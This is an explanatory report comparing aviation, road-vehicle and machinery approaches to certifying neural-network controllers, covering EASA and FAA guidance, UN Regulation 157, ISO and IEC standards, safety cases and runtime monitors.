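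The committee plans to include reinforcement learning in a second issue of ED-324. EUROCAE's page lists a report for June 2027 on what the standard lacks in this area, but the report is not yet a set of rules. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes a way to build a safety argument for reinforcement-learning controllers and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

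A developer might try to avoid the exclusion by training a second network to copy the first one's commands, which would count as supervised learning. The assessor would then have to ask why the first network's commands were right. This approach works better when a trusted source of answers already exists, such as the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replace.

### EASA writes rules first, the FAA starts with cases

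EASA's approach, called learning assurance, is meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will also perform well on inputs it hasn't seen. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with design down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for data, training and verification of the trained network, which makes a W.

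One of EASA's objectives is a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. A standard formula shows why this is difficult. Suppose that training picks one network out of M possible ones, using n examples drawn independently from the conditions of use. With probability 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each is stored in 8 bits, there are M = 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln M is about 72,000. With 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the formula allows the true error rate to be up to 60 percentage points above the training error rate. Reducing that gap to one point would take 360 million examples.

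A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. The network is fixed before the test begins, so M is 1, and 23,000 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. That is still far too imprecise for a function that is allowed to fail at most once in 100,000 hours.

More refined formulas exist, but EASA's own research project, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), found that networks scoring better on some measures based on the size of their weights generalise worse. The project also tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect the answer, and no method could isolate even some of them. The methods were useful, but experts still had to interpret the results.

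EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published the proposal NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to the drone site 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. A second proposal will apply its general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

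In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with advanced automation, which may operate with no human present. Until the rules are final, EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects. It has said it will initially accept only supervised learning, and nothing at Levels A or B.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It also plans to start with frozen networks, and it has told companies which characteristics of the finished network they should measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

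- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in each output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA's roadmap calls for using existing certification methods wherever they are adequate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report published in June, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also assesses runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk.

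A crucial question for neural flight controllers is whether a runtime monitor can lower the assurance level that the network has to meet. ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers assign different levels, such as A and C, to independent components that would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. With a Level A monitor and backup controller, a network might then come within ED-324's limit, but this route is not yet accepted. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level merely because a network is part of a larger system, and that runtime monitors are among the methods still under study.

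### A cruise-altitude adviser with FAA approval

The clearest example of an accepted learned function is the Recommended Cruise Level from avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. It uses a small neural network to suggest the best altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an FAA-approved issue paper. This approval covers a method of showing compliance and does not certify a finished product. A Collins employee co-wrote the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

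The function is strictly limited to Level D and to giving advice, which the pilot decides whether to follow. Being a small part of a larger system did not exempt the network from any of the normal requirements. It is also an unusually easy case, because the conventional algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input an assessor wants to check. If a controller were trained by reinforcement learning to fly the aircraft, there would be no pilot to judge its outputs and no reference answers to check them against.

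In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approval to go to a system that warns of runway overruns and the next to one that detects other aircraft. Both systems inform the crew and do not operate the controls. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, mentions no approvals.

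### Road vehicles: approval before sale or recall afterwards

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a new car model. A national authority examines the documents, has samples tested and approves the design. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, none of which covers how well driving software drives. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate crashes and force a recall, as with other defects. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

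UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, shows what type approval can ask of a black box. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and for some situations the regulation defines "preventable" with a formula. If a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid hitting it, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and that the time to collision as it enters the lane is more than

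v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed in m/s, 6 m/s² is the braking deceleration, and 0.35 s allows for the system's reaction. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the limit is 0.85 s, or a gap of 5.1 m. If the other car cuts in closer than that, a collision is allowed under the regulation. Every "never collide" requirement needs exceptions like this one, which an inspector can test on a track without knowing whether the controller is a neural network.

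Track tests can cover only a few cases, so the authority also audits the manufacturer's safety analysis. Germany's approval authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021, for use on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h with a driver ready to take over. The approval applies to the whole driving system and doesn't certify any network inside it for use elsewhere.

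UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving in general, with a vote due in June 2026. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring in service. A UN regulation takes at least six months to come into force after a vote, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it yet.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the cruise control, the main claim might be that the car keeps its distance on dry motorways. That claim could rest on three others: the monitor switches in time, the sensors see vehicles far enough away, and the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s². A proof would support the first, and tests would support the other two. An assessor can then look for a missing claim, such as one about wet roads, or for evidence that doesn't support its claim.

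A safety case suits learned controllers because it can combine different kinds of evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a sound argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

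UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It gives developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for performance and favours no particular technology. Federal law does not require compliance.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a memory error that changes a weight. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault because the system isn't good enough, such as when a network doesn't recognise a person pushing a bicycle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component and its data, verify them, build an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component in service. It sets no general numerical limit on errors, and it is a preliminary specification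 that needed less consensus than a full ISO standard.

ISO 26262 lets engineers assign the full integrity level of a safety requirement to a runtime monitor if the monitor and the network are sufficiently independent and can each meet the requirement. The monitor must then meet ASIL D, the highest level, while the network needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. This works for hazards that the monitor can detect and prevent without the network, such as a command to accelerate into the car ahead.

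### Machinery: keeping the network out of the safety function

The industrial standard IEC 61508 discourages AI but barely covers it. Its current edition, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at the three highest of its four integrity levels. The entry is about using AI to correct faults, and it dates from a time when AI often meant hand-written rules. Developers can still use a technique that is not recommended, but they must justify it. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how to apply functional safety to learned components but sets no requirements.

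The usual solution is to separate control from protection. In a chemical plant, an ordinary controller runs the process, and an independent safety system shuts it down if the pressure gets too high. The controller doesn't have to meet IEC 61508's requirements for safety systems, but the engineers can't claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. If they can't defend even that figure for a neural network, the shutdown system has to meet the plant's accident limit by itself, like the guard on an aircraft. This approach suits plants better than aircraft because most plants can shut down safely. So can a robot arm behind a fence, which stops moving when somebody opens the gate.

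From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to stay within a defined task and movement space, which in practice calls for some kind of guard. It doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

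*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components of electricity and water supplies, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles through those sectors' own rules, so EASA is writing its own requirements.

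The sectors compare as follows:

| Sector | Evidence asked for | Learning methods admitted | Credit for a runtime monitor | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Learning assurance plus the usual system and software evidence | Supervised and frozen at first, not at Levels A or B | Under study | EASA, before service |
| Aviation, US | Agreed for each project | Frozen networks first | Decided case by case | FAA, before service |
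| Road, type approval | Safety audit and track tests | No general restriction | Part of the overall assessment; explicit in ISO 26262 | National authority, before sale |
| Road, US | No federal evidence on driving competence before sale | No federal restriction | No federal rule | Manufacturer, with NHTSA acting afterwards |
| Machinery and plants | Evidence for the safety functions | AI discouraged in safety functions | Yes, if the protection is independent | Manufacturer, or an independent body for some learned safety components |

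### Can a disciplined process replace proof of behaviour?

Supporters of a process standard can point to the good record of DO-178C, which doesn't require proof. A similar process should remove many errors from a learned system. For example, a review could reveal that the training data contain no night landings. Testing might miss this gap because the test images often come from the same collection.

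The ED-324 committee also argues that the process isn't the only safeguard. The usual safety assessment still comes first, the standard doesn't apply above Level C, and the objectives are stricter where the effects are more serious. The committee considers an installed network ordinary software that either meets its requirements or doesn't.

The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on development and too little on evaluating the network that actually flies. This is a strong objection. Each step of conventional software development produces something that a reviewer can read and compare with the step before, but a reviewer of a neural network can read only the records of how it was made, not the trained network itself. Training usually starts from random weights, so a developer who repeats the process with the same data can get a different network. The process records would be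 almost identical, even if one network brakes in a situation where the other accelerates. Learned systems also lack the decades of safe flights that could show the process works anyway.

But most of the FAA's six characteristics are measurements on samples, so they don't prove safe behaviour either. They can reveal a poor network and support a modest claim about its error rate, but they have the same limits as any other test when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

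Some researchers would replace the fixed list of process steps with an argument about the product. The FAA and NASA are considering an approach called Overarching Properties, which requires developers to establish that the specified behaviour is what the users need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical Level A system. After touchdown, neural networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline, and an autopilot steers.

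Paul and colleagues call their results promising but in need of further work, and their report is not FAA policy. Innocuity is particularly hard to show for a network because nobody can trace its weights to functions. Their argument therefore also includes a requirement on the flight management system that receives the networks' output.

For now, the dispute matters mainly for Levels A and B. Where a failure has limited effects, a disciplined process combined with measurements of the finished network is a reasonable basis for approval, and the FAA has accepted that basis for the cruise-altitude adviser. The ED-324 committee has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B, although it includes the regulators and many of the companies that would benefit most from it.
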